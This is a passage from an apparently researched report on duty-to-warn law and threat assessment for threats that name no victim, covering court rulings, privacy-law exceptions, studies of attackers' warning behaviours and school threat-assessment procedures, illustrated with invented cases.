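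In a law review article titled *Volk v. DeMeerleer*, Jaclyn Greenberg (2017) argued that the ruling bases the duty on the existence of therapy alone, without any finding that the patient is dangerous. She feared a return to the idea that mental illness makes a person a threat. Her objection is stronger against the wording of the holding than against its effect, because a psychiatrist whose patient shows no sign of danger can meet the duty by competently recognizing that. But her criticism does apply to the burden on such a psychiatrist, who may have to go to trial to prove it.

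### How legislatures answered

Unlike these courts, legislators have mostly limited the duty to identifiable victims. Within a few years of *Petersen*, Washington's lawmakers amended the state's commitment law so that the duty arose only when a patient made an actual threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. *Volk v. DeMeerleer Study* (Kuszler and Price, 2018), a survey that the Washington legislature commissioned from the state university's law school, reports that Delaware's legislature cut the duty back to identifiable victims after the state's courts had recognized a duty to the general public. The survey also lists Nebraska, where *Lipari* arose, among the states that now require an identifiable victim.

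Vermont went through the same cycle faster. In *Kuligoski v. Brattleboro Retreat* (2016), a hospital had discharged a young man with a psychotic illness to his parents. He stopped taking his medication and attacked a repairman working on a furnace in his grandparents' building. The Vermont Supreme Court held that the people treating him could owe a duty to tell the parents enough about the risk for them to act on it. Justice Tobriner had wanted Alameda County to do the same for the mother of James F. In 2017 Vermont's legislature passed a statute whose declared purpose was to negate *Kuligoski*.

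A similar attempt to narrow *Volk* failed. One bill, summarized in the Washington State Legislature's *ESB 5800*, would have limited clinicians to a duty to warn that arose only after an actual threat to a reasonably identifiable person. The legislature instead paid for the university's survey. Kuszler and Price counted 34 states with a duty to warn or protect, nine jurisdictions that left disclosure to the clinician's discretion, and eight states that recognized neither. Only Washington and Wisconsin extended the duty to any foreseeable victim, and the 2021 commentary on *Maas* still listed those two states as the exceptions.

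Later courts have also found limits in *Volk*. In *Jackson v. City of Mountlake Terrace* (2017), which Kuszler and Price describe, police took a man to a Seattle-area hospital for a mental health evaluation. The staff decided he did not qualify for commitment and released him, and within hours he committed a murder. The federal judge found no duty to the victim, because a single evaluation was not the continuing relationship that *Volk* requires. The broad duty therefore applies to a clinician who has known a patient for years but not to one who evaluated him only once, hours before the killing. That is odd in terms of risk, though a longer relationship does give a clinician more chances to ask about possible violence.

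A 2013 New York gun law requires mental health professionals to report patients they judge likely to cause serious harm to themselves or others. The report goes to a county official, who can pass the patient's name to state authorities, who can check whether the patient has a gun license. A clinician can comply with the law even if the patient has spoken only of killing "people", because the report is about the patient and is meant to keep guns from him.

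### Permission to disclose

Many clinicians who have no duty to disclose a vague threat are still allowed to. The federal health privacy rule, issued under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, generally bars doctors, hospitals and insurers from revealing what they know about patients. An exception, 45 CFR 164.512(j), allows disclosure when the provider believes in good faith that it is necessary to prevent or lessen "a serious and imminent threat" to the health or safety of a person or the public. The information must go to someone reasonably able to prevent or lessen the threat, such as the target, a police officer or a parent who has the keys to the gun cabinet.

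The words "or the public" make this exception much wider than the duties in most states. A patient who says he will open fire in a crowd somewhere tomorrow has not identified a victim under California's Civil Code or a location under Colorado's statute. The federal rule still allows his psychiatrist to call the police, which casts doubt on what Colorado's lawmakers said about Holmes's therapist. The exception covers only a threat that the clinician honestly believes is serious and imminent, and a stricter state confidentiality law can still forbid the disclosure.

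Some states add their own permissions to disclose. Kuszler and Price found that Alaska lets clinicians disclose to protect "other individuals or society", while Rhode Island's law covers only the patient's family. In 2016 Colorado passed a law allowing mental health professionals to share information from clients with schools and the police. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 17-1183* (2017) was intended to remove a condition that was keeping that law from taking effect.

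Canada's leading case, *Smith v. Jones* (1999), concerns a stronger form of secrecy, solicitor-client privilege, which protects what a client tells a lawyer or an expert the lawyer has engaged. The Supreme Court of Canada used pseudonyms for the parties. A man faced a charge of aggravated sexual assault on a prostitute from Vancouver's Downtown Eastside, and his lawyer sent him to a psychiatrist to prepare his defense. He told the psychiatrist in detail how he planned to murder other women who worked there. The psychiatrist asked the courts for permission to tell the police and prosecutors, and the courts granted it.

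A later Ontario judgment, quoted in Alexi's *Can solicitor-client privilege be set aside in the interest of public safety?*, sets out the case's test. A judge must consider whether there is a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, whether the risk is of death or serious bodily harm, and whether it is imminent. The women of the Downtown Eastside met the first condition, although nobody could have warned each of them, and a court applying *Thompson* might well have called them a large amorphous group. The Canadian judges also considered a threat against everyone in a city. They thought it might be too vague to override the privilege, but accepted that it could do so if the danger was extreme and imminent. They allowed disclosure of only the parts of the psychiatrist's affidavit that showed the danger.

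*Smith v. Jones*, a comment in the *Alberta Law Review*, approved of the decision in principle but described it as "more likely to vex than help" people facing hard choices about disclosure. The court allowed the psychiatrist to speak but did not hold that he would have been liable for staying silent.

### What clinicians fear, and the evidence for it

Critics of *Tarasoff* predicted that patients would hide their worst thoughts or avoid therapy, and that therapists afraid of lawsuits would turn away the people who most needed them, according to *Maas v. UPMC* (2021), an article in Pennsylvania's bar journal. A duty to protect anyone who might foreseeably be harmed makes each of these fears more reasonable. In *Volk decision* (2018), Hanscom, then head of the Washington State Medical Association, called the new standard an "unreasonable and far-reaching expectation". She advised doctors to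 document every assessment and to consider a patient's family, colleagues and social circle, and sometimes a wider group, as possible victims.

Kuszler and Price surveyed clinicians about a year after the *Volk* ruling and received 217 replies. Half said they had already changed how they practiced, and 70 percent were considering changes. Of the 92 who described what they had done, a third were less willing to accept high-risk patients and 28 percent refused them outright. One reported calling the police about patients who posed no immediate threat, to have a record of the call. Other providers told the researchers they now asked fewer questions, nearly the opposite of what the majority in *Volk* wanted, because they feared hearing something vague that they would then have to act on.

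The survey is weak evidence of how common such behavior was. Clinicians with a grievance were more likely to answer, two of the nine organizations approached produced no replies, and the researchers warned that their percentages were not statistically significant. Insurers had received no claims arising from *Volk* and had not raised their prices. The *Volk* majority cited a 1984 study that found that *Tarasoff* had neither discouraged therapists from treating dangerous patients nor led them to commit more of them. It also quoted research suggesting that when therapists did disclose threats, the effect on therapy was small or even good, partly because almost half of the targets were relatives or partners. That research is reassuring about threats with a known target, but a therapist who reports a remark about "people" has no relative or partner to bring into the treatment.

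In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards estimated that mandatory duty-to-warn laws raised homicides by about 5 percent. American states adopted duty-to-warn laws at different times, and some required a warning while others only permitted one. Edwards compared changes in homicide within states that adopted such laws with changes over the same years in other states, which controls for fixed differences between states and for nationwide trends. He gave the same explanation as the critics, that patients stay silent or avoid therapy and therapists avoid dangerous patients.

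The comparison cannot show whether any of this happened, because homicide totals contain no information about who was in therapy or had avoided it. Many of the laws date from the 1980s and 1990s, when homicide rose and then fell steeply, by different amounts in different states. If crime was already rising faster in the states that adopted mandatory laws, the method would attribute some of the rise to the laws. Econometricians have since shown that this kind of comparison can also mislead when states adopt a law in different years and its effects grow over time.

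The size of the estimate is another reason for caution. If people who were in treatment, or would have been in treatment without the laws, committed one homicide in ten, the laws would have had to increase this group's killings by 50 percent to raise total homicides by 5 percent. Classifying the states' laws is also difficult. Kuszler and Price found that many states used "warn" and "protect" interchangeably, and that some imposed a duty on certain clinicians but gave others discretion.

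Edwards's result is still the most direct test of whether compulsory warnings save lives, and it is evidence against the assumption that they do. It is much weaker evidence about threats with no named target, because nearly all the mandatory laws applied only when a patient had threatened someone identifiable. The estimate therefore cannot isolate the effect of a duty like Washington's, which may make clinicians even more wary but also gives them reason to question and treat patients in cases where a warning could not help.

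## How threat assessors judge a threat that names nobody

A duty to protect is useful only if the professional who has it can tell a dangerous person from one who only sounds dangerous. Threat assessors are investigators and psychologists who specialize in this judgment. They took much of their method from the US Secret Service, which protects the president.

### Making a threat and posing one

In 1992 the Secret Service began a five-year study of everyone known to have attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent American since 1949. *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (Fein and Vossekuil, 2000) reports on the 83 people the study found.

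None of the 43 people in the study who carried out an attack had sent the target a direct threat beforehand, and fewer than a tenth of all 83 had threatened either the target or the police. Two-thirds had said or written things that suggested they were considering an attack, but to relatives, friends and colleagues, or in a diary. Before the study, people who researched assassination had often treated those who make threats and those who attack as the same group.

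Fein and Vossekuil therefore wanted police to ask whether a person posed a threat, rather than whether he had made one. They had already drawn this distinction with Gwen Holden in *Threat Assessment* (1995), a research brief for police. They warned that an officer who waits for a threat may neglect better evidence. The NASP guidance for schools also distinguishes making a threat from posing one. Secret Service agents still open each case by asking whether a person has the intent and the capability to attack, according to Police1's *How the Secret Service investigates threats before they become attacks*.

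This change of question makes a missing name matter less, because the speaker's words become only part of the evidence. An assessor may learn a good deal about a man from his purchases, diary and recent behavior without knowing whom he has in mind.

The man may not know his target either. Many of the 83 had considered more than one. Some who wanted to be famous thought about attacking governors and members of Congress before settling on the president or vice president, and others attacked whomever they could reach. John Hinckley considered several targets and changed his mind before he shot President Reagan, so if he had made the kind of specific threat the Colorado judge looked for, it might have named someone else.

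The method does not fully fit a threat with no named target. Secret Service agents begin with a person to protect and ask who might attack him. They can study the president's schedule and move him away from a window. An assessor who has only a worrying speaker cannot take such steps. Fein, Vossekuil and Holden allowed for this by telling investigators to establish whether the subject seems to have chosen a target yet, but most of their other questions about targets assume that he has.

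### An invented case

Mark, an invented example, is 27 and lost his job at a furniture warehouse in March after a row with a supervisor. One evening in June he tells his sister that "a lot of people are going to find out what this feels like". He won't say who, where or when. She calls the police, who pass the case to a detective trained in threat assessment.

The detective can use two sets of questions. Borum and Reddy (2001) wrote the first, in *Assessing Violence Risk in Tarasoff Situations*, for clinicians in the position of Poddar's therapists. They recommended reasoning from the facts of the individual case instead of relying mainly on statistics about violent reoffending. Their questions follow the acronym ACTION: attitudes that support violence, capacity, thresholds crossed, intent, others' reactions, and noncompliance with efforts to reduce the risk.

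The other set comes from *The Role of Warning Behaviors in Threat Assessment*, a 2012 paper by J. Reid Meloy, Jens Hoffmann, Angela Guldimann and David James that forms part of Guldimann's *Polizeiliches Bedrohungsmanagement bei Stalking* (2016). The paper describes eight warning behaviors, which are changes in conduct that suggest the danger is growing, "whether the actual target has been identified or not". One is leakage, which means telling a third party about an intention to do harm. Mark's remark to his sister is probably leakage, and the detective has to find out whether he means it.

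**Grievance.** The detective starts with Mark's grievance over the warehouse. Almost everyone in the Secret Service study had a grievance, but so do most people who lose a job, so she needs to know whether Mark thinks his would justify violence. The grievance may also help her identify a target. *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) draws on FBI and police files on 63 people who opened fire in public places in the United States between 2000 and 2013. In 73 percent of the cases the shooter had a known connection to the place he attacked, and about a third of the adults attacked a current or former workplace. The warehouse is therefore a possible target, but she has to consider other places too. CNA's *Trends and Recommendations Mass Public Shootings* (2026) counts 198 mass public shootings since 1966, and only 55 percent of the attackers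 were directly connected to the location.

Meloy and colleagues define **fixation** as an increasingly pathological preoccupation with a person or a cause. The detective asks Mark's sister whether he returns to the subject more often than he did in April, whether his opinions have hardened, and whether he has dropped his friends. A fixation on the supervisor would suggest a victim. A fixation on how rich people treat workers would be just as worrying, but it would suggest only a class of people, so it wouldn't help anyone decide whom to warn.

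**Identification.** People moving towards an attack sometimes see themselves as soldiers or take earlier attackers as models. If Mark has been reading about mass shooters and speaks of one with admiration, the detective should take his remark much more seriously. If she finds nothing of the kind, she should not be much reassured. Silver and colleagues found that 21 percent of their shooters had researched past attacks, but in another 46 percent of cases the files did not settle the question. Among the cases that could be settled, the proportion was nearly two in five.

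**Capacity.** The detective then asks whether Mark could carry out an attack. In the FBI study, 40 percent of the shooters had legally bought a gun for the purpose, and 35 percent already had one. She therefore learns little about his plans if he has owned a rifle for ten years, though she learns how bad an attack could be. She would learn more about his plans if he had bought one in May. A clean record should not reassure her much, since only 35 percent of the adult shooters had any criminal conviction.

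**Preparation.** Borum and Reddy ask which thresholds a person has crossed, and Meloy and colleagues call research, planning and preparation for an attack "pathway" behavior. Some of this behavior, such as buying ammunition or body armor, can be noticed even when the target is unknown. Other signs may never appear. Only 14 percent of the shooters the FBI studied had approached or watched their targets, probably because most of them already knew the place. The time available also varies. Among shooters whose planning time was known, 77 percent had planned for at least a week, but among those whose preparation time was known, more than half spent a week or less getting weapons and equipment.

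At this point the detective wants to talk to Mark to learn whether he is attracted to the idea of violence or is planning it. A respectful interview lets him explain himself and shows him that somebody has noticed. But Fein, Vossekuil and Holden warned that it can also push a desperate person to act before "they put me away".

Three of the warning behaviors concern acceleration. An energy burst is an increase in the frequency or variety of activities related to the target, usually in the days or weeks before an attack. The detective knows of no target, so she has to compare Mark's activity with his ordinary routine, which makes the sign less reliable. Novel aggression is a first act of violence unconnected to the plan, with which he may be testing whether he can carry out an attack. Last-resort behavior is anything that shows he sees no alternative to violence, such as a farewell letter.

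Borum and Reddy's last two questions are about the people around him and his response to help. An assessor would ask whether his sister believes he could carry out the threat, whether any of his friends encourage him, and whether he would see a doctor or let his brother keep the rifle.

The detective can judge how concerning Mark is without knowing which people he meant. If Mark has been working at another warehouse since May, still has the hunting rifle he bought at 18, is embarrassed by what he said, and agrees to hand the rifle over, the detective can treat him as a low concern and check again in a few weeks. If he instead bought a rifle in May, has stopped looking for work, punched a stranger last week, and has given his dog away, he needs urgent attention.

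Meloy and colleagues compare each assessment to a single frame from a film. A new fact can change the rating, and a high rating does not mean an attack is likely. They think only a small proportion of people who cause high concern would act even if nobody intervened.

### What the checklists add

Assessors also use printed instruments, partly so they forget nothing. The WAVR-21, which Stephen White and Meloy designed for workplaces, has 21 items. Meloy and colleagues treat the first five as red flags, none of which requires a victim's name: motives for violence, homicidal fantasies or preoccupations, violent intentions or expressed threats, skill with and access to weapons, and planning or preparation.

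Meloy's TRAP-18, for suspected terrorists, consists of the eight warning behaviors and ten characteristics that take longer to develop. Deisinger's *Summary of Proximal & Distal Warning Behaviors* (2021) lists a combination of personal grievance and moral outrage as one of the ten. Someone who has lost a job or a partner comes to identify with the victims of a religious or political event he did not experience. This characteristic helps assess a person who is angry at a whole category of people. In one comparison of terrorists with nonviolent people who had worried the authorities, pathway behavior, identification, energy bursts and last-resort behavior were more common among the terrorists, while direct threats were less common. Later studies had different results on energy bursts.

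Both instruments organize judgment and neither produces a probability. Silver and colleagues concluded that no "checklist, or algorithm" identifies a future shooter.

### Why detail matters if attackers rarely threaten

O'Toole's 2000 scheme for the FBI rates a threat as more serious the more direct and detailed it is. That seems to conflict with the Secret Service's finding that attackers rarely make direct threats. If both are right, it isn't obvious what to do about Mark, who gave no details.

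The conflict comes partly from different definitions of "direct". O'Toole called a threat direct because of what it stated, whoever heard it, whereas Fein and Vossekuil counted only threats that reached the target or the police. A man who tells a friend on Monday that he will shoot the governor on Friday has leaked his plan. He has also made a direct threat by O'Toole's definition, but not by Fein and Vossekuil's.

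They also worked in opposite directions. O'Toole started with threats and asked which were the most dangerous, whereas Fein and Vossekuil started with attackers and asked what they had said. If, to use invented figures, 2 in 100 detailed threats and 4 in 2,000 vague ones led to an attack, a detailed threat would be ten times as likely to lead to one, but two-thirds of the attacks would still follow vague threats. An assessor with time for one case should take the detailed threat, but she should not close the file on the vague one.

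The evidence on leakage supports keeping such a case open. Silver and colleagues found leakage in 56 percent of their cases. Peterson, Erickson and colleagues (2021), in *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings*, examined 170 people who carried out mass shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019 and found that 79 of them (46.5 percent) had told somebody beforehand. The true figure is probably higher, because the study used public sources and counted missing information as a no on some questions. School shooters had the highest rate of leakage, at 12 out of 13. A 2019 Secret Service review of 41 school attacks also found that most of the attackers had communicated their intentions.

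Of Peterson's 79 leakers, 44 had spoken only of violence in general. She and her colleagues concluded that assessors who concentrate on specific threats may miss chances to intervene. But by "specific" they meant that the person had threatened a shooting, so it is unclear how many of the 44 left out the target. An older study that Meloy and colleagues cite is more relevant. Of 30 adult mass murderers, 20 had leaked, and half of those 20 had given the place, the victims or the time. The other ten leakers had made at least one threat without a place or a group of victims. James Huberty, who attacked a McDonald's in San Ysidro, California, in 1984, said "I'm going hunting".

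A speaker may name no victims because he hasn't chosen any. In 64 percent of the FBI's cases, the shooter had specifically targeted at least one of the people he shot. In many of the others, he may have had no name to reveal.

Professionals with a duty to protect rarely hear these remarks. Only three of Peterson's 79 leakers told a mental health professional and two told the police, while 15 told a coworker or boss and 14 told a wife or girlfriend. People who had been in counseling were much more likely to have leaked, which she and her colleagues interpreted as a sign that leakage is often a cry for help. That may be right, but the link could also arise because better-documented lives have more records of both counseling and threats.

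Motive may explain why research on threats gives inconsistent results. James, Farnham and colleagues (2022), in *Threats to public figures and association with approach*, reviewed studies of people who wrote disturbing letters to public figures. Attacks were too rare to study, so the researchers had asked who later tried to approach the public figure in person. Among people who wrote to Hollywood celebrities, threats made no difference to the likelihood of an approach. Among people who wrote to members of Congress, those who made threats were less likely to approach, while in a sample of celebrity stalkers they were more likely to. James and colleagues then followed 126 new cases and sorted them by motive. Certain kinds of threat predicted an approach when the person had a grievance but not when he wanted a relationship, and the link disappeared when they combined the two groups. On this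 evidence Mark's remark deserves more weight because he has a grievance, though everyone in the study had written to a known public figure.

### People who show the same signs and do nothing

Most of these figures describe people who attacked. *Sharing Information to Stop Mass Shootings* (Schildkraut, Martaindale and Greene-Colozzi, 2026) examined 171 mass public shootings by 175 people, all of whom had shown identifiable warning behaviors. An assessor can learn from this what to look for, but not how many other people behaved the same way and hurt nobody. The shooters the FBI studied displayed an average of 4.7 "concerning behaviors" each, but plenty of unhappy people would score as high, because the list includes low mood, trouble at work and quarrels with other people.

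Studying plots that failed only partly solves the problem. In 2021 Secret Service researchers published an analysis of 67 averted plots against American schools, which is valuable because it includes people who never carried out an attack. But plots come to light when someone notices signs, so the analysis can't cover people who planned in silence, or those who talked about an attack and lost interest. Nobody can be sure which plotters would have gone ahead, either. Meloy (2012), writing for Oxford University Press's blog, called this the paradox of the field.

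Assessors need comparisons between attackers and people who threatened but did not attack, and only a few researchers have made them. Meloy and Hoffmann compared German school shooters with students who had threatened an attack without meaning it. The shooters were much more likely to show pathway behavior, fixation, identification, novel aggression and last-resort behavior. The two groups did not differ in leakage. Both samples were small, but the leakage result makes sense, because cases reach an assessor when the person has told someone, so leakage cannot do much to distinguish between them.

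*The copycat phenomenon after two Finnish school shootings* (Lindberg, Sailas and Kaltiala-Heino, 2012) compared 77 adolescents with one another. Doctors had referred them for psychiatric evaluation for threatening a school massacre, after school shootings in November 2007 and September 2008. Finnish police recorded 87 such threats between the two shootings, up from five to ten a year before the first. The study found that 34 of the 77 wanted revenge on identified people, while 27 were driven by anger and hatred in general.

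*Adolescents expressing school massacre threats online* (Lindberg, Oksanen and colleagues, 2012) used the ACTION questions to compare the 17 adolescents who made their threats online with the 60 who spoke or wrote theirs elsewhere, often to a teacher or friend. Among those whose medical files gave an answer, 6 of 13 online threateners had a clear intention to act, against 8 of 57 of the others, and 9 of 16 had made preparations, against 11 of 50. The online group were more often depressed and bullied, and far fewer had a history of delinquency. Many of the others had blurted out a threat in a quarrel.

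The study doesn't show that typing a threat makes it more dangerous. A single post can go unnoticed more easily than a single remark to a teacher, so the online threats that reached a doctor probably came from the more persistent writers. The researchers thought the length of the obsession mattered more than the medium. They measured signs of risk, not later violence, in a small group whom the authorities had already identified as worrying. A classmate or police officer also had to see the online threats, and neither can see a private conversation with a chatbot.

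The most recent comparison is larger and uses violence itself as the outcome. In *Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners*, Almond, Zamany and colleagues (2026) surveyed 257 people in the United States and Canada who admitted threatening someone between 2015 and 2020, of whom 133 said they had later been violent. The violent participants reported an average of 5.3 of the eight warning behaviors, and the others about 2. Some 68 percent of the violent group had researched, planned or prepared an attack, against 19 percent of the rest, and the figures for leakage were 61 and 14 percent. Direct threats differed much less between the groups, at 83 and 73 percent. When the researchers considered all the behaviors together, pathway behavior, energy bursts and novel aggression were the best predictors, each associated with three to four times the odds of violence.

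This evidence supports the detective's decision to look at what Mark has done, but it has serious limits. The participants were paid volunteers recalling their own past, and someone who remembers hitting a person may also remember more of what led up to it. Violence included shoving and spitting, although 24 people reported an actual or attempted homicide. About half the participants had been violent, a far higher proportion than in any group the police are likely to screen, and the signs' predictive value depends heavily on that proportion. Every participant had threatened a specific person, group or organization, and nobody has done the same study with people who threatened no one in particular.

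Studies that start with threats and track what happens next avoid some of these problems. Meloy and colleagues report that Frederick Calhoun reviewed 3,096 threatening or otherwise inappropriate communications to American federal judges and court officials from 1980 to 1993. Violence followed in about 4 percent of cases, and in another 4 percent the person took some step towards it. Suspicious activity, such as loitering around a courthouse at odd hours, was 40 times as likely to end in violence as a threatening communication. His study also concerned known targets, but its results are consistent with the Secret Service's view that conduct is better evidence than words.

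Meloy and colleagues accept that nobody can predict which of the people who cause high concern will attack. They recommend intervening with all of them because they expect few attackers to come from outside the group. This approach depends on warning signs reaching an assessor. Stateline's *Most mass shooters show warning signs before attacks, study finds* reports that Schildkraut and her colleagues found these signs scattered among relatives, friends, coworkers and institutions, none of whom knew enough to see a pattern. The approach also depends on the kind of intervention, since most of the people who receive it would have hurt nobody. Talking to someone and locking their rifle in a brother's cabinet would burden them much less than arresting them.

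## How school teams handle threats against no one in particular

In American schools, a standing team does the work that the detective did in Mark's case. In 2019–20, 64 percent of public schools had a threat assessment team, according to *School Threat Assessment Toolkit* (Cornell, Maeng and colleagues, 2024). By 2024–25 nearly all had a team or something equivalent, according to a survey of 1,746 principals by the research institute RAND and the Secret Service, reported in Campus Safety's *97% of Schools Have Behavioral Threat Assessment and Management Teams* (2026).

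Cornell and colleagues recommend a team of at least three people. An administrator, often the assistant principal, leads the team and may also handle discipline. A counselor, psychologist or social worker interviews the student and keeps in touch afterwards. The third member is a police or security officer, ideally one trained to work in schools. Teachers supply information but seldom join, because they have classes to teach. Few cases need the whole team, and an administrator can settle some minor ones alone.

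Most of the research concerns one method, the Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines. Dewey Cornell, a forensic psychologist at the University of Virginia, and his colleagues began developing it in 2001. They also carried out most of the studies of how well it works, and Cornell discloses a financial interest because he runs a company that trains schools to use it.

### The five steps

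School Threat Assessment Consultants' *Forms for the Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines* include the current decision tree, which dates from December 2024. Teams use it for any expression of intent to harm someone, whether or not the intended victim knows about it. In an emergency, such as when a student is on the way to school with a gun, staff instead call 911 and follow the school's crisis plan.

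The team first interviews the student, the witnesses and any intended victim, and writes down the exact words. The interviewer asks the student what he said, what he meant by it, why he said it and what he plans to do now. If he expressed no intention to harm anyone, and did nothing to suggest one, there was no threat. Cornell and colleagues describe a boy who said he was going to be a serial killer for Halloween. He meant his costume, but a rumor spread that he was planning to kill people.

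The team then tries to resolve the threat as transient, meaning the student has no lasting intention to harm anyone. A joke, a figure of speech or a burst of anger qualifies if the student takes it back or explains it convincingly. If the student does have that intention, or the team can't tell, the threat is substantive and the team must take precautions. The team is more likely to be unsure when a student has threatened nobody in particular, because it has no intended victim to ask about the student's tone or earlier quarrels.

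The forms list 18 observations to help teams decide whether a threat is transient or substantive, and teams do not add them up into a score. Admitting the remark and apologizing for it suggest a transient threat. Repeating it, planning, seeking accomplices or an audience, and having access to a gun suggest a substantive one. *CSTAG Quick Reference* (2025) has a similar list for substantive threats that also includes written plans. A team can check most of these signs without knowing whom the student had in mind.

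At the third step, the team divides substantive threats into serious and very serious. A threat to hit or fight someone is serious, and a threat to kill, rape or badly injure someone with a weapon is very serious. The category depends on the harm threatened, not on how likely the student is to carry it out. A substantive threat to shoot up a school is therefore always very serious, so the team's response depends mostly on the second step, where it decides whether the threat is transient or substantive. For any substantive threat, the team protects possible victims, warns the intended victim and that child's parents, looks for a way to settle the conflict, and disciplines the student if appropriate.

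A very serious threat leads to a fourth step, a safety evaluation. The school may suspend the student briefly or place him elsewhere while a mental health professional interviews him and the police look for evidence of planning. The interviewer tries to find out whether he needs urgent treatment and why he made the threat. Nobody has to declare him dangerous or harmless, a judgment that Cornell's company considers beyond current knowledge. In the fifth step, the team writes a safety plan, stays in contact with the student, and changes the plan if it isn't working.

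*BTAM* (Daviess, 2026), a research review for the nonprofit CNA, describes a case in which the fifth step failed. In 2013 a student at Arapahoe High School, near Denver, killed another student and himself after a team had rated him a low-level risk. The team had written a safety plan but did not consider all the available information and did too little to follow up.

### One remark, two outcomes

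Owen, an invented 15-year-old student, says at lunch one Tuesday, "I'm going to shoot up the school," and a girl at the table tells a teacher. He can only mean his own school, but he names no victim among its 900 students and gives no date.

Suppose first that Owen has just failed a chemistry test. He immediately tells the assistant principal that he said it, that he was furious, and that it was a stupid thing to say. The girl and two other friends remember the same words and say he was groaning with his head on the table. None of them has heard him say anything like it before, his record is clean, and his mother says there is no gun in the house. The assistant principal and the counselor agree that he has no lasting intention to harm anyone. Owen stays in class and apologizes to his friends, his mother comes in to talk, and the counselor sees him about his schoolwork. The team files a few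 pages so that it will know about this incident if he says something similar again.

Now suppose Owen denies it. The girl has heard him say it three times since September, and yesterday he told her to stay home on Friday. His father keeps a deer rifle in an unlocked closet. Owen has no single enemy, but for a year some boys on his bus have been filming him and posting the clips. He tells the assistant principal that everyone watched them. The team can't resolve the threat as transient, and it counts as very serious because he threatened to shoot people.

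An adult stays with Owen in the office while the school's police officer searches his bag and locker. His father goes home and hands the rifle to the police, who also examine Owen's phone. The school psychologist interviews Owen that afternoon, asks about guns and suicide, and learns that he has been thinking about killing himself. He spends four days at home with an aunt, who stays with him the whole time, and sees a psychiatrist. When he returns, he takes a different bus and spends an hour a week with the counselor, and the officer checks his bag each morning. The school disciplines the boys who made the clips. The team reviews the plan after two weeks and then every month.

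A school that punished only the words would have treated Owen the same way both times. If he had said only that people were going to die, without mentioning the school, the team could have followed the same steps, because each step starts with the speaker.

### Protecting a school when there is nobody to warn

The third step includes warning the intended victim, but Owen has not chosen one. Teams can sometimes treat a group as the intended victims. If a student threatens "everyone on this bus", for example, the forms have a place to list all the riders. If the threat is against a whole school, the team has to rely on other measures.

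The parents are the most useful people to tell. In the James F. case, Justice Tobriner wanted the county to inform the mother, and school teams routinely inform parents. Parents know whether there are guns at home, and the interviewer asks what they can do to keep their child away from weapons. Supervision matters as much. It is sometimes safest to keep a student at the school he threatened. Cornell and colleagues warn that sending him home may protect nobody if no adult watches him there and he can still get a weapon.

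Staff can also check for weapons. In *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985), the US Supreme Court allowed school officials to search a student on reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than the police usually have to meet. Officials can search a bag or a locker on that basis, but searching the home requires a parent's consent or a warrant.

The team can use the mental health interview to learn some of what a known victim would have told them, such as whom the student blames and for how long. The interviewer has to adapt the standard questions because several are about "this person" and what this person deserves.

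Finally, the principal can notify staff and families. Telling staff is easy to justify, because a teacher who knows about Owen can raise the alarm if he appears at a side door on Friday. Writing to every family is harder to justify. Unlike Alameda County, the principal has all their addresses, but parents can do little with the warning except keep their children at home, and publicity may encourage imitators. A letter makes most sense when a rumor is already spreading and the principal can correct it.

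A letter can describe the threat without naming Owen. To reveal more, the school needs an exception to the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, the federal law that generally forbids schools to release information from a student's records without consent from a parent, or from the student if he or she is 18 or older. One exception, in 34 CFR 99.36, covers emergencies. Officials may consider all the circumstances, and if they find an "articulable and significant threat" to the health or safety of the student or anyone else, they may give information from the records to anyone who needs it to protect people. "Articulable" means that they can explain what the danger is and which facts point to it. They must record that explanation and whom they told. If they had a rational basis for their decision at the time, the US Department of Education will not substitute its judgment for theirs.

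This exception suits threats with no named target, because officials have to explain the danger but don't have to identify a victim. The school could give the police Owen's disciplinary file on the second set of facts but not on the first, where the team had concluded that he was no danger. The act covers only records, so a teacher who overhears a remark can repeat it to the police without relying on an exception. Like the health privacy rule for doctors, the regulation permits disclosure but does not require it. Its wording is slightly looser, since the health rule requires the threat to be imminent as well as serious, but the disclosure must still relate to an emergency.

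### How often students carry out their threats

Most assessments end early. In Florida in 2021–22, teams using Cornell's method classified 13.4 percent of cases as serious and 4.7 percent as very serious, according to University of Virginia researchers (2023).

The largest study of what students did after a threat assessment is *Student Attacks Following a School Threat Assessment* (Kerere, Cornell and colleagues, 2026). It found 1,533 attacks or attempts in 14,126 cases from 1,692 Florida schools, a rate of 10.9 percent. Serious injuries followed in 38 cases, about one in 370. *Violence following a threat assessment* (2026), by members of the same team, again found a rate of about 10 percent, in 166 schools across five states. Daviess reports that of the 234 attempts in that study, 57 were stopped in time, 102 led to an assault without injury, 68 caused minor injuries and 7 caused serious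 ones.

Students attempted threats classified as serious or very serious more often than those classified as transient. In Florida, they attempted 7 percent of transient threats, 33 percent of serious ones and 30 percent of very serious ones. In the five states, the figures were 8, 21.5 and 29 percent. But a team counts a threat as carried out if the student assaulted somebody, and most of these assaults did little or no physical harm. The 30 percent figure therefore doesn't mean that nearly a third of the students who threatened to kill people tried to do so. In Florida, students who had threatened a fight were at least as likely to attack as those who had threatened to kill, which would make sense if the label reflects the harm threatened rather than its likelihood.

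The University of Virginia's *VA Student Threat Assessment Guidelines Research* reports that students attempted 2.5 percent of the threats in an earlier study of 844 cases from 339 Virginia schools. Substantive threats were 36 times as likely as transient ones to lead to an attempt. In the first year of the Florida research, students attempted 17 percent of the 621 threats whose outcome schools had recorded, according to the University of Virginia (2022). Schools probably differ in which scuffles they record as attempts.

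The Virginia researchers also had raters classify 148 of the cases from written accounts. The raters agreed on 70 percent, moderately better than chance. At that rate, raters could often disagree about a remark like Owen's, which can only be transient or very serious, and the decision has large consequences.

School staff supplied both the classification and the outcome in these studies, so a team that knew about a later fight might have described the original threat as more serious, which would make the gap look larger than it was. Teams also took precautions against substantive threats, which should have prevented some attacks and made the gap look smaller. None of the figures separates threats against a whole school from threats against one classmate. Florida has since changed its method. According to the Florida Department of Education's *Florida Model Manual* (2026), a 2023 law required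 the state to develop its own assessment instrument.

### Suspension and race

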